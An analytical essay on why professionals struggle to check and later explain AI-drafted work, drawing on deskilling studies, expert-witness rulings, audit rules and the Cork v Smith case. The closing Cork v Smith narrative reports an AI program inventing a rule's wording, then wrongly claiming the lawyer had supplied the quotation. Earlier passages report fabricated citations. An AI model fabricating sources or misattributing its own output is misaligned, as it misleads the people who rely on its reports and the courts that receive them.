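Most reviewers can check some of what they approve. The lawyer could confirm that the report describes the right site and that the survey it cites exists. But better AI systems tend to make fewer of the errors that an outsider can find. Language models without search sometimes invent references, which anyone can discover. Models with search invent fewer, but they still cite real sources that do not support the claim. Lotz and Wenzel put the share of such citations at roughly a quarter to a half for current models with web search. It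 usually takes someone who understands a cited paper to see that it does not support a conclusion about the site.

### The validation problem

Companies often adopt AI to take work off their most skilled people, but finding a confidently stated error in fluent work takes those same people's skills. Bara (2026) calls this the validation paradox in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for teams that work with AI. Unlike Yuvaraj's paradox about legal work, which concerned the hours that checking takes, this one concerns who is able to check, so giving reviewers more hours would not solve it.

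How much this matters depends on who is using the AI system. A hydrogeologist who has it draft a report can check the draft thoroughly and may still save time. A lawyer who uses it instead of hiring a hydrogeologist saves the fee, but then nobody involved can check the report.

Bara offers no field data. The paradox is also overstated for work that people can test without understanding how it was done. Someone who cannot program can still see that a payroll program has paid everyone twice. But someone has to choose what to test for, and when an agent writes its own tests, someone has to judge whether they test the right thing.

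Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system from Cologne in which a language model proposes features of tumour tissue that might matter and writes code to measure them. The system tests each piece of code on ten sample image tiles, and an AI reviewer can revise failing code up to three times. These tests show that the code runs in reasonable time, but they cannot show that the feature makes medical sense. SPARK could work with only the few cell and tissue types supplied by a preprocessing step built on pathologists' annotations, so the experts had done much of their work before the model proposed anything.

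### Losing the skill, or never learning it

Bara predicts that senior staff will catch AI errors well at first, then get worse over months of reduced practice without anyone noticing. The argument rests on older research, mostly from aviation and healthcare. Newer studies have started to test it directly.

The best-known study of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. They were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.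 The result also may not carry over to tasks such as reading a contract, which is quite unlike watching live video for polyps.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and gave half the programmers an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it do the work. The experiment covered only one short session, so it cannot show how people develop over a career.

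I would not read either result as proof that AI use ruins professionals.

 

They suggest two problems: experts may lose some of their skill, and beginners may never acquire it. The second is harder to fix. Lotz and Wenzel warn that someone who has never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one correctly, and they want pathologists' training to preserve skills that daily work no longer seems to need. Bara mentions a similar proposal from software teams, "manual days" on which people work without AI. Losing a skill does little harm if a machine can do the checking, but for the groundwater pages a trained person may be the only check.

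### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal plans only after being in *responsible charge* of the work. The model law from NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who reviews finished drawings without having taken part in the design has not been in responsible charge. On that view, even a careful reading of a completed AI draft would not allow an engineer to seal it.

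Florida also requires an engineer who seals plans to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, such as the method of analysis or the choice of materials, in enough detail to leave little doubt of their competence. The engineer has to show only that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, not defend them as they would against a hostile lawyer. The state lets one engineer take over plans that another has sealed, but only if the new engineer re-creates the work behind them and keeps the calculations. An engineer who had to do the same for an AI design would lose much of the time the AI system saved.

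The society's ethics board applied these ideas to AI in a 2024 opinion. An engineer had used AI drafting tools to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and reviewed them only cursorily. The plans contained misaligned dimensions and left out safety features that local regulations required. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider the tools unethical in themselves. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, and an engineer who stamps plans without reading them may never have to answer questions about them.

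### Expert witnesses

Expert evidence is the law's strictest test of whether people understand what they have signed. Most signers face questions only after something has gone wrong, but expert witnesses must answer them before a jury may rely on their opinion. The questions come from an opponent who is paying another expert to find the flaws. A judge can also exclude an opinion even if it is correct and has caused no loss.

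American federal courts assess expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering the expert must show that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Some judges used to leave doubts about these requirements to the jury. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), a 2023 amendment therefore made explicit that the judge must find that the opinion more likely than not meets each one.

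In *Dura Automotive Systems of Indiana, Inc. v. CTS Corporation*, Posner (2002) explains how far an expert may rely on other people. Dura wanted CTS to share the cost of cleaning up solvents that had polluted the wells of Elkhart, Indiana. It had to prove that groundwater under CTS's plant could have reached the wells in the late 1970s, which required a mathematical model. Dura's only expert, a hydrogeologist named Nicholas Valkenburg, admitted at his deposition that he was not an expert in such models and that colleagues at his consulting firm had done the modelling.

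Posner accepted that an expert may use assistants. They normally need not testify, because the other side can question them at depositions and ask the expert how carefully he supervised them. A physician who is not a radiologist may also rely on an X-ray. But a scientist is "not permitted to be the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". A chest surgeon, for example, could not tell a jury that a radiologist should have spotted a cancer sooner, because he would only be repeating another radiologist's opinion.

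Dura tried to save its case by submitting sworn statements from four of the modellers six months after the deadline for expert reports. The statements hurt more than they helped, because one described building a model as "an iterative process that requires the exercise of sound technical judgment", which confirmed that the modellers had made choices Valkenburg could not assess. Posner wrote that without the modellers' testimony, Valkenburg's would have "rested on air". The court upheld the exclusion of Valkenburg's testimony, and Dura lost. Posner added that using the same software to map the wells' current catchment area might have been routine enough to allow.

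Judge Diane Wood dissented. Valkenburg had set important inputs himself. For example, he told the modellers to raise the assumed pumping rate from five to six million gallons a day. CTS had spent much of a four-day deposition questioning him about such adjustments. In Wood's view, he had left the modellers mainly the choice of software. Someone who approves an AI system's groundwater analysis may have contributed much less than Valkenburg, perhaps only the question the system was asked to answer.

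Dura could have called the modellers to testify if it had named them in time, but the warehouse lawyer has no equivalent witness. An employee of the AI developer could explain how the company trained the system, but probably not why this report assumed that the solvents would spread at a particular speed.

### Experts who could not explain the tool, and one who could have checked

*Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in Saratoga County, New York, concerned a trust that had kept a property in the Bahamas. A beneficiary thought the trustee should have sold it sooner, and his expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the delay had cost. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot. According to the court's opinion, he could not recall what he had asked it, what sources it had used or how it worked. He insisted that using AI this way was generally accepted in his field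 but could not name a publication that supported him.

The judge himself asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He thought any variation cast doubt on the tool, but the answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in most damages claims. The more serious defect was that nobody could repeat or examine Ranson's own check, so it gave his figures no support.

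The judge had already found that the trustee had done nothing wrong and that Ranson's calculations were unreliable for other reasons, including a start date more than three years too early, so Copilot did not decide the case. The judge still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing, where New York courts test whether a scientific method is generally accepted. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman considers a special rule for AI unnecessary, since experts have always had to "show their work", whether they used a spreadsheet or a chatbot. That seems right about Ranson, who would have had much the same problem if he had used a spreadsheet and lost it.

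*How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), in which a damages expert relied heavily on two commercial tools to score the importance of patents. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores, and its machine learning had apparently named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. He understood how the other, IPLytics, worked, but he gave its factors equal weight without explaining how they related to a patent's value. The federal court in Delaware excluded his testimony. He had to justify using a tool to assess the patents, as well as describe its arithmetic.

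In *Kohls v. Ellison* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on misinformation, submitted a sworn declaration supporting Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. He had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and it cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but did not do so for the declaration. He stood by its substance, and the judge accepted that the mistake was innocent.

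She excluded his testimony anyway. Because the case was at an early stage, she considered his competence, personal knowledge and credibility rather than carrying out a full Rule 702 analysis. She called Hancock's account of the error, in which he said he had not checked the citations, "helpful, thorough, and plausible", but held that false citations in a document signed under penalty of perjury had shattered his credibility. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

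Minnesota did not need him in the end. The judge refused to block the law on the same day, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyer represented the challengers. An appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026 because one challenger had waited too long and the other lacked standing to sue, as Moreno (2026) reports in *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*.

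Courts have treated smaller errors more leniently. Dyer and colleagues describe *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), in which Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, garbled a citation in an expert's declaration. The cited article was real, so the judge struck only the paragraph that relied on it, but said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, an expert's use of ChatGPT was revealed only at his deposition. His report apparently contained many misquotations. His own side asked to replace him and the defendants asked the court to exclude him, but the case ended in September 2025 before the judge ruled on either request.

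### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. A party might avoid Rule 702's four reliability tests by not calling an expert. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

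The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on the proposal, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered machine-generated evidence and that the proposal addressed a speculative problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

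In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule but produced a revised draft that covers only AI, requires notice to the other side and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The draft would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculates that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a discussion with technical experts for 15 October 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

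The draft's commentary on systems that nobody can explain is still useful. A judge should usually find that such a system has not met the test. But the party offering the evidence may overcome this by calling an expert who can describe how the system was trained and point to validation studies showing a low error rate. The drafters also want judges to consider whether those studies resemble the case at hand, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

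### Instruments and specialists nobody audits

Professionals have long relied on things they cannot check. A family doctor does not test the laboratory's blood analyser or reread the radiologist's scans, yet people still treat her approval as legitimate. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to demand more of a lawyer who relies on an AI system.

The comparison depends on why the doctor's reliance is reasonable. Laboratories validate an analyser against reference samples and don't have to recheck it each time they use it. Lotz and Wenzel point out that this works only because the analyser's task is fixed and the samples are representative of that task. A radiologist's error rate may be unknown, but she can explain what she saw, and in a lawsuit the other side can question her under oath. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court allowed evidence from DNA software after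 a hearing at which experts explained its formulas and produced peer-reviewed studies.

| Relied on | Validated for this task? | Error rate known? | Can anyone explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood analyser | Yes | Yes | Laboratory staff, in general terms |
| Radiologist | Through training and licensing | Seldom for the individual | The radiologist |
| DNA software in *Wakefield* | Yes | Studied by experts | Experts who know the method |
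| Chatbot answering a new question | No | Only as an average over other questions | Nobody who made the judgement |

A measured error rate and a specialist who can answer questions can each make up for the lack of the other, but a chatbot answering an unfamiliar question provides neither.

An AI system's average benchmark score is a poor substitute for the expertise to check its work. Suppose a system answers 99% of routine property questions correctly but only 60% of unusual ones, and one question in ten is unusual. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%. A lawyer without specialist knowledge would see only that average, while a specialist would recognize that a question about groundwater is unusual and that the relevant figure is 60%.

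The reviewer also cannot question the system as she could a radiologist. She can ask it for reasons, but Lotz and Wenzel cite experiments in which models' stated reasoning left out influences that had shaped their answers. A radiologist's account of her own thinking may be partly wrong too, because people invent reasons after the event. But the reviewer can ask a radiologist about other scans and compare her answers with what other radiologists would say, and the radiologist could lose her licence if she lies.

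Some AI systems deserve the kind of trust doctors place in an analyser. A tool that reads one type of scan has a fixed task, so researchers can measure how often it is wrong. Larger systems can get some of this reliability from their parts. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system in which an AI agent calls separate image-analysis tools, searches databases and links its answers to named sources. Developers can validate each tool, and a doctor can follow the links. The agent's choice of tools and inputs remains unvalidated, and judging that choice still takes someone who knows the field.

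## Why a reviewer cannot later say what was checked

A lawyer who knows leases well and reads an AI system's report carefully may still be unable to say two years later what she checked. Approval software records that she approved the report and usually when, but seldom why, so she has to remember her reasons.

### What an approval log leaves out

Suppose a colleague of the warehouse lawyer reviews a similar report properly. She spends two hours comparing it with the lease, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve". The firm's system stores this entry:

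- Document: lease report, version 1, AI draft
- Reviewer: her name and user number
- Opened: 14:05
- Approved: 16:10
- Changes: none
- Comment: none

This is good evidence that she approved that version of the report. But the report turns out to be wrong about who pays for repairs to the roof, and the client sues. At her deposition, the client's lawyer asks:

- Which statements did you compare with the lease, and which did you accept because they looked right?
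- Where in the lease did you look for the duty to repair the roof?
- Did anything in the draft make you hesitate, and what settled the doubt?
- Did your approval cover the repairs, or only the dates the client had asked about?

A reader cannot answer any of these questions from the entry, which would look the same if she had opened the report and gone to a meeting. An approval log is much better evidence that a reviewer was careless than that a reviewer was careful. The three minutes in the warehouse log prove that the lawyer cannot have read forty pages, but two hours would prove very little about what the lawyer read.

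Adding fields to a log does not necessarily help. Hospital logs may include the AI system's confidence scores, but according to the newsletter AI Health Pulse, these do not explain a decision. The newsletter also reports a 2025 survey in which only 22% of 182 American hospital leaders were confident they could give regulators or payers a complete explanation of an AI system within 30 days. Even a complete explanation of the system would not include a doctor's reasons for agreeing with it.

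A useful reason can be short. "Roof: checked clauses 9 and 11, landlord pays under 11" takes half a minute to write and would answer the second question. If clause 11 actually makes the tenant pay, the note would also give the client proof of the mistake, which may be partly why comment boxes stay empty.

### Little to remember

People generally remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, a finding called the *generation effect*. The best-known study of AI and memory for one's own work, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), had 54 people write essays in three sessions, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two people in each of the other groups.

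The study's recordings of brain activity, which got most of the publicity, are of little help here. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more brain connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad.

The sample was small, and only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users worked unaided and unaided writers got ChatGPT. In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also found that the study's results and discussion contradict each other on which group quoted better in the fourth session. They doubt that reciting one sentence is a good test of learning, since understanding matters more. The original researchers also asked participants about their arguments but did not report the answers. Those answers would have been closer to what a court wants from a reviewer, who needs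 to explain her reasoning and can consult the document.

The search-engine users quoted about as well as those without tools. Stanković and colleagues think this undermines the claim that delegating more to a tool builds up a mental "debt". But one would expect this result if the trouble comes from letting something else write the text.

The closest thing to a replication is Bergh and Vassar's *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), which analysed 55 computing students who solved three programming problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the web search group could accurately recall a line of their own code, against 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 4% of the web search group and 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall any line.

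On a wider quiz about the tasks, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the others 53%, and the gap was about the same after two days. The ChatGPT users apparently learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting faster. They also spent less time on the work, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which may explain part of the difference. But their code was better, scoring 89% compared with 69%. A firm could likewise get better reports by using an AI system but be less able to explain them in court.

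Students doing exercises are a poor stand-in for professionals. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarship, makes this point about experienced scientists. It also cites a randomised study by Barcaui in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than those who studied by traditional methods. An experienced property lawyer knows what to look for in a lease and might remember more of it than a student would.

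*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 participants, some of them professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each piece and asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their own code and 80% in the AI-assisted code. The difference was larger in how they found them, with participants attributing 59% of their finds in self-written code to remembering the original, but only 34% in the AI-assisted code.

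So they could still judge the AI-assisted code, but more often had to work it out again from scratch. A lawyer at a deposition is in the same position. Given the lease and an hour, she could probably say whether the report is right, but that would be a new review, and the client is asking about the original one.

The people in these experiments had at least written prompts and worked with the answers. A reviewer who receives a finished draft may do less. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that offered only general snippets. The agent users did worse on a quiz about their own code, which they could not see while answering. The six agent users who let edits through automatically averaged 62%, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged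 78%. The second group also knew more about web development beforehand, so this is only weak evidence that approving changes in smaller pieces helps.

Reviewers might remember more if they expected questions. Oertel and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which handing part of a task to a tool weakened people's memory of it, but only slightly when they knew a memory test was coming. Professionals know in principle that somebody may sue, but they rarely know which of their approvals will matter.

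### One report among thousands

If a lawyer approves eight reports every working day and a client questions one of them eighteen months later, she will have approved about 3,000 more by then. Most will have been about similar leases, so even if she vividly remembers checking a clause, she may be remembering a different report.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of confusion with 184 people. They came up with solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, they recognised about 87% of the solutions they had worked on. But they also wrongly remembered working on 39% of the solutions they had never seen when the problem was familiar, and 18% when it was unfamiliar. The unseen solutions to familiar problems included distinctive names, such as "AquaClean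 bio-magnetic kelp" for cleaning the sea, which should have made them easier to reject.

People also lost track of which ideas were their own. When the chatbot had supplied an idea and the participant had written the sentence about it, the participant had an estimated 38% chance of correctly naming the idea's source, which is worse than random guessing. Since the only other answer was "on my own", most of the errors must have been people claiming the chatbot's idea as theirs. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. A lawyer who tidied the wording of an AI draft could therefore sincerely testify that she had worked out the tenant's rights herself.

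People can also invent reasons without noticing. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photos of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photo they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people missed the switch, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

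A reviewer who cannot remember what she checked will probably describe her normal practice instead, such as "I always check the repair clauses." She may not be evading the question, and if her method is consistent, she may be right about what she did. American federal courts allow evidence of a person's habit to prove what that person did on a particular occasion. The client's lawyer can use the same rule to show that the reviewer habitually approved reports in three minutes.

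### Owning a judgement

A fuller record of how the document came about may not make up for unreliable memory. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that such a record leaves out the most important thing. Ye's main example is peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication. Suppose an AI system suggests that a paper's sample is too small, and the reviewer includes this criticism in her report. A trace of the conversation shows that the AI system raised the criticism first, but the trace can be identical whether she then studied the paper and concluded that the criticism was right or pasted it in without understanding it.

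According to Ye, someone owns a judgement when they understand the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, can answer a challenge to it and accept responsibility for correcting mistakes, no matter who thought of it first. A reviewer can therefore own a criticism that an AI system wrote and fail to own one that she typed herself. Asking or detecting whether she used AI doesn't show which judgements she owns. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to catch reviewers who had broken a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations. This gave the organisers evidence of AI use, but little idea of whether those reviewers could have defended their reviews.

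Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", which are decisions that a named person must be able to explain and defend. In peer review, these might be the paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. For a lease report, they might be when the tenant can leave and who pays for repairs. Nobody would have to keep every prompt, and Ye is wary of detailed tracking because workers who lose credit for admitting that they used AI have a reason to switch to private tools that leave the employer no record.

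Ye's position paper is built on two illustrative cases and does not test the checkpoints, which would be hard to enforce afterwards. The warehouse lawyer could study the lease for a week before her deposition and then explain it perfectly, although she had no such understanding when she clicked "approve". A box marked "I understand and endorse this" would only add a second click. Written reasons are better evidence, but an AI system can write those too. To find out whether a reviewer owned a judgement when she approved it, someone would probably have had to question her at the time.

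### Working papers that an outsider can follow

Auditing has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors and keep *working papers*, a file of the tests, evidence and conclusions behind their opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, sets the rules for this file in its standard *AS 1215*. The file must enable an experienced auditor with "no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The version that takes effect on 15 December 2026 also requires the file to identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An approval log would supply very little of this beyond the reviewer's name and the date.

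The test's original wording appears in the Federal Register (2004), and the idea came from the General Accounting Office's standard for government audits. The PCAOB also considered a practice very like an approval click, in which auditors, as they often do, work through a checklist and initial each step. The board's explanation of the standard says that initialled steps "should be supported with proper documentation in the working papers". Under the standard, auditors' oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that they did work missing from the file.

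British regulators have started to apply such rules to AI. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, said in *AI in audit* (2025) that the audit file must document automated tools that use AI, but need not contain everything the firm knows about how a tool works. In March 2026, the FRC published what it calls the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance discusses how auditors can gain appropriate confidence in these tools' output. Its examples include using AI to summarise board minutes and to review contracts when testing a company's revenue, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*.

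The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidance explains how existing auditing standards apply and creates no new ones. The FRC says that the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for the audit's quality. So a partner who uses an AI system to read 500 contracts still needs a file that another auditor could follow.

The audit test avoids the difficulty with Ye's idea because it depends on whether a competent stranger can follow the work, not on what was in anybody's mind. It cannot stop people from writing up checks they never made, and it is expensive. It works partly because regulators inspect audit files, whereas a lease report may go unread until somebody sues.

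### Professionals without AI forget too

Lawyers and doctors forgot their reasons, and made up better ones, long before ChatGPT, so it may seem unfair to blame AI for this. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, the students without AI got only about half marks on the quiz they took minutes after finishing. Dr Labinjoh, the cardiologist in *McCulloch*, gave evidence nearly eight years after she saw her patient, and her note was incomplete.

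This is largely right about memory, since the experiments show differences of degree, but Dr Labinjoh also had a note. Professionals who do the work themselves usually leave traces of their thinking without trying to. A lawyer writing the warehouse report from scratch might have put a pencil mark beside the clause that lets the tenant leave, changed 2034 to 2028 in her second draft, and emailed a colleague to ask how much notice the tenant had to give. She would not have done any of this to protect herself in court, but years later it could still show what she had looked at and where she had changed her mind.

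Mistakes along the way can also help people remember. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said that errors they had made while programming later helped them decide where to look for the planted ones. A reviewer who approves an AI draft unchanged has no such errors of her own to draw on, because she neither wrote nor edited it.

The contrast is weaker in some kinds of work. A radiologist who looks at a scan and dictates "normal" may leave no more of a record than someone who approves an AI draft. And if a lawyer used the AI system to test the draft, the record of prompts and outputs can preserve more than her notes. If the warehouse lawyer had asked the system which clause kept the tenant there until 2034, the record would show that she had doubted the date and tried to check it, if the court could obtain it. Because she did not ask, it would contain only the request for a report and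 the forty pages that came back.

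## How checks weaken when several people review in turn

The warehouse lawyer approved her report alone. Many firms would also have asked a partner to review it, to catch anything the lawyer missed. How much this helps depends on whether the partner checks the report herself or relies on the lawyer's check.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a batch of AI drafts contains 100 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 20% of the errors in whatever she checks. The first reviewer catches 80 and passes on 20. If the second checks everything afresh, and her misses are independent of the first reviewer's, she catches 16 of those 20, and four errors reach the client.

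Suppose the second reviewer sees her colleague's approval and, three times in four, adds her own without checking. Of the 20 errors that reach her, she lets 15 through unread. She checks the other five and catches four, so 16 errors reach the client. In general, if the first reviewer misses a share *m₁* of errors, and the second defers with probability *d* and misses a share *m₂* of the errors she checks, the share that reaches the client is *m₁* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m₂*).

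| Arrangement | Errors reaching the client, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 |
| Two reviewers, second always checks | 4 |
| Second defers half the time | 12 |
| Second defers three times in four | 16 |
| Second always defers | 20 |

The first reviewer may also relax because she knows somebody else will look. If this raises her miss rate from 20% to 25%, and the second reviewer still defers three times in four, 20 errors reach the client. One careful reviewer would have let through the same number, but the firm is now paying two people and its log shows two approvals.

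Reviewers can also miss the same errors when neither defers to the other. Suppose 50 of the errors are so easy that both reviewers always find them, and each reviewer misses 40% of the other 50. Each still misses 20 errors overall, but on average eight get past both, twice as many as the simple calculation gives. For the same reason, a second property lawyer would have been little help with the groundwater pages.

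Deferring is often sensible. A partner who redid every associate's research would have time for nothing else, and she can safely skip checking some drafts if she can tell which ones are doubtful. The figures are based on the assumption that she can't tell, and so defers as often on bad drafts as on good ones. That assumption fits AI output fairly well because a fluent draft shows few signs of error.

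### An invented insolvency rule

In *Cork v Smith*, the English case about a non-existent insolvency rule, the judge gave an unusually detailed account of reviewers relying on one another, setting out the events almost minute by minute (Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*). UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls it "an unfortunate case of delegation" in which the work ended up with an AI system.

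An insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of failed companies, was moving to a new firm. In March 2026 the law firm Pinsent Masons applied for a court order transferring his cases. Judges nearly always decide such applications without a hearing. The draft order also released him from liability for his past work. Judge Mullen knew of a power to do this for companies in administration, but not for those in liquidation. On 20 March the court office emailed Pinsent Masons to ask what power it was relying on.

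Three solicitors handled the reply. The most junior, called Lawyer A in the judgment, had qualified fairly recently. Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, had qualified in 2018, and Steven Cottee, the partner in charge, had more than 25 years' experience.

Lawyer A put the court's question to an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program first suggested rule 12.39, which is about inspecting court files. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, under which the firm had made the application, and got the answer that paragraph 5 expressly allowed release. When Lawyer A asked for the paragraph's exact wording, the program produced a passage in the style of a real rule, with a warning that the wording might not be exact and that Lawyer A should check it on the government's legislation website. The real rule 12.37(5) concerns who may apply when one of the departing office-holders is an administrator.

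Lawyer A emailed the invented text to Poulton that day without mentioning AI. Poulton had once searched the Insolvency Act for this power without finding it. But she knew courts sometimes granted release anyway, so it seemed plausible that her colleague had found something she had missed. She asked Lawyer A to draft a letter to the court setting out the rule.

Lawyer A had the AI program write the letter ten days later.

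| Time on 30 March | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | Lawyer A sends the draft to Poulton and Cottee |
| 1.10pm | Cottee replies that it looks "good to go" |
| 2.00pm | Poulton tells Lawyer A that she is checking the letter |
| 2.10pm | Poulton says the letter is "fine" |
| 2.27pm | Lawyer A asks the program again what the rule says |
| 2.42pm | The program's last reply recommends checking the text before filing |
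| 2.51pm | Lawyer A sends the letter to the court |

Cottee later said he had taken the quotation at face value. Poulton said she had given the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Her approval therefore added almost no further scrutiny, and Cottee's depended on Lawyer A having looked up the rule.

After 2.27pm, the program repeated the invented text, again recommended checking it, and offered to search for it but could not retrieve it. When Lawyer A asked where the quotation had come from, the program answered, wrongly, that Lawyer A had supplied it. Lawyer A then described the text as more of a paraphrase. The program recommended quoting the real rule or, failing that, removing the quotation marks and rewording the passage. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks but left the passage in italics after the words "which provides as follows". Poulton did not know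 about the change, so the letter that reached the court differed slightly from the one she had approved.

The judge looked at that chapter of the rules from time to time and was surprised to learn of such a clear power. He opened the rule and found no such power in it. Poulton had a similar reason for doubt, since she had looked for the power herself, but she resolved it by trusting her colleague. The application was also uncontested, so there was no opposing lawyer to notice the mistake.

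### The second letter

On 14 April the court office told the firm that the quoted words did not exist and asked where they had come from. Lawyer A went back to the AI program, whose first answer was that the quotation was genuine but came from paragraph 8. Lawyer A pasted in the whole of rule 12.37, and the next answer was that the wording was not in the rule and that the honest course was to admit this and withdraw the claim. Lawyer A instead asked the program to explain why the first letter had referred to paragraph 5.

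Meanwhile Poulton asked Lawyer A where the text had come from and said the letter needed to explain if it was a summary. Lawyer A replied that it was a summary. Poulton then wrote that they should describe it as a summary conclusion "drawn from X Y and Z" and apologise for the confusion. She assumed there had been some research and was asking for an account of it. Lawyer A copied her message word for word into the AI program, which supplied provisions for X, Y and Z.

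The draft came with advice to make sure the explanation matched how the firm had actually arrived at the wording. Poulton checked that the provisions cited were accurate, which was more than she had done the first time. She was still "confused" about why the first letter had mentioned paragraph 5, but she approved the new one and did not send it to Cottee. Her check could not catch the main falsehood, because the provisions were real but the account of how the firm had used them was false. She would have had to ask Lawyer A how the first letter came about and press for a proper answer to catch that.

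Mullen found the explanation "impossible to accept". He later described the letter as a rationale constructed after the event, because Lawyer A appeared never to have had one.

### How the court reconstructed events

On 16 April the judge ordered the writer of the letters and the responsible partner to file witness statements, and asked whether AI had generated the text. Poulton and Cottee each filed one and confirmed it under oath at a hearing on 18 May. Poulton attached her emails and messages with Lawyer A. The firm's compliance officer, Julie Herriott, produced its AI policy and 59 pages of Lawyer A's chats with the program.

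Lawyer A, the only person who had used the AI program, gave no statement. The firm cited Lawyer A's junior status and its own duties as an employer, and offered to arrange evidence from Lawyer A if the court wanted it. Nobody cross-examined Poulton or Cottee, and Mullen stressed that he was making no final findings of fact about any of the lawyers.

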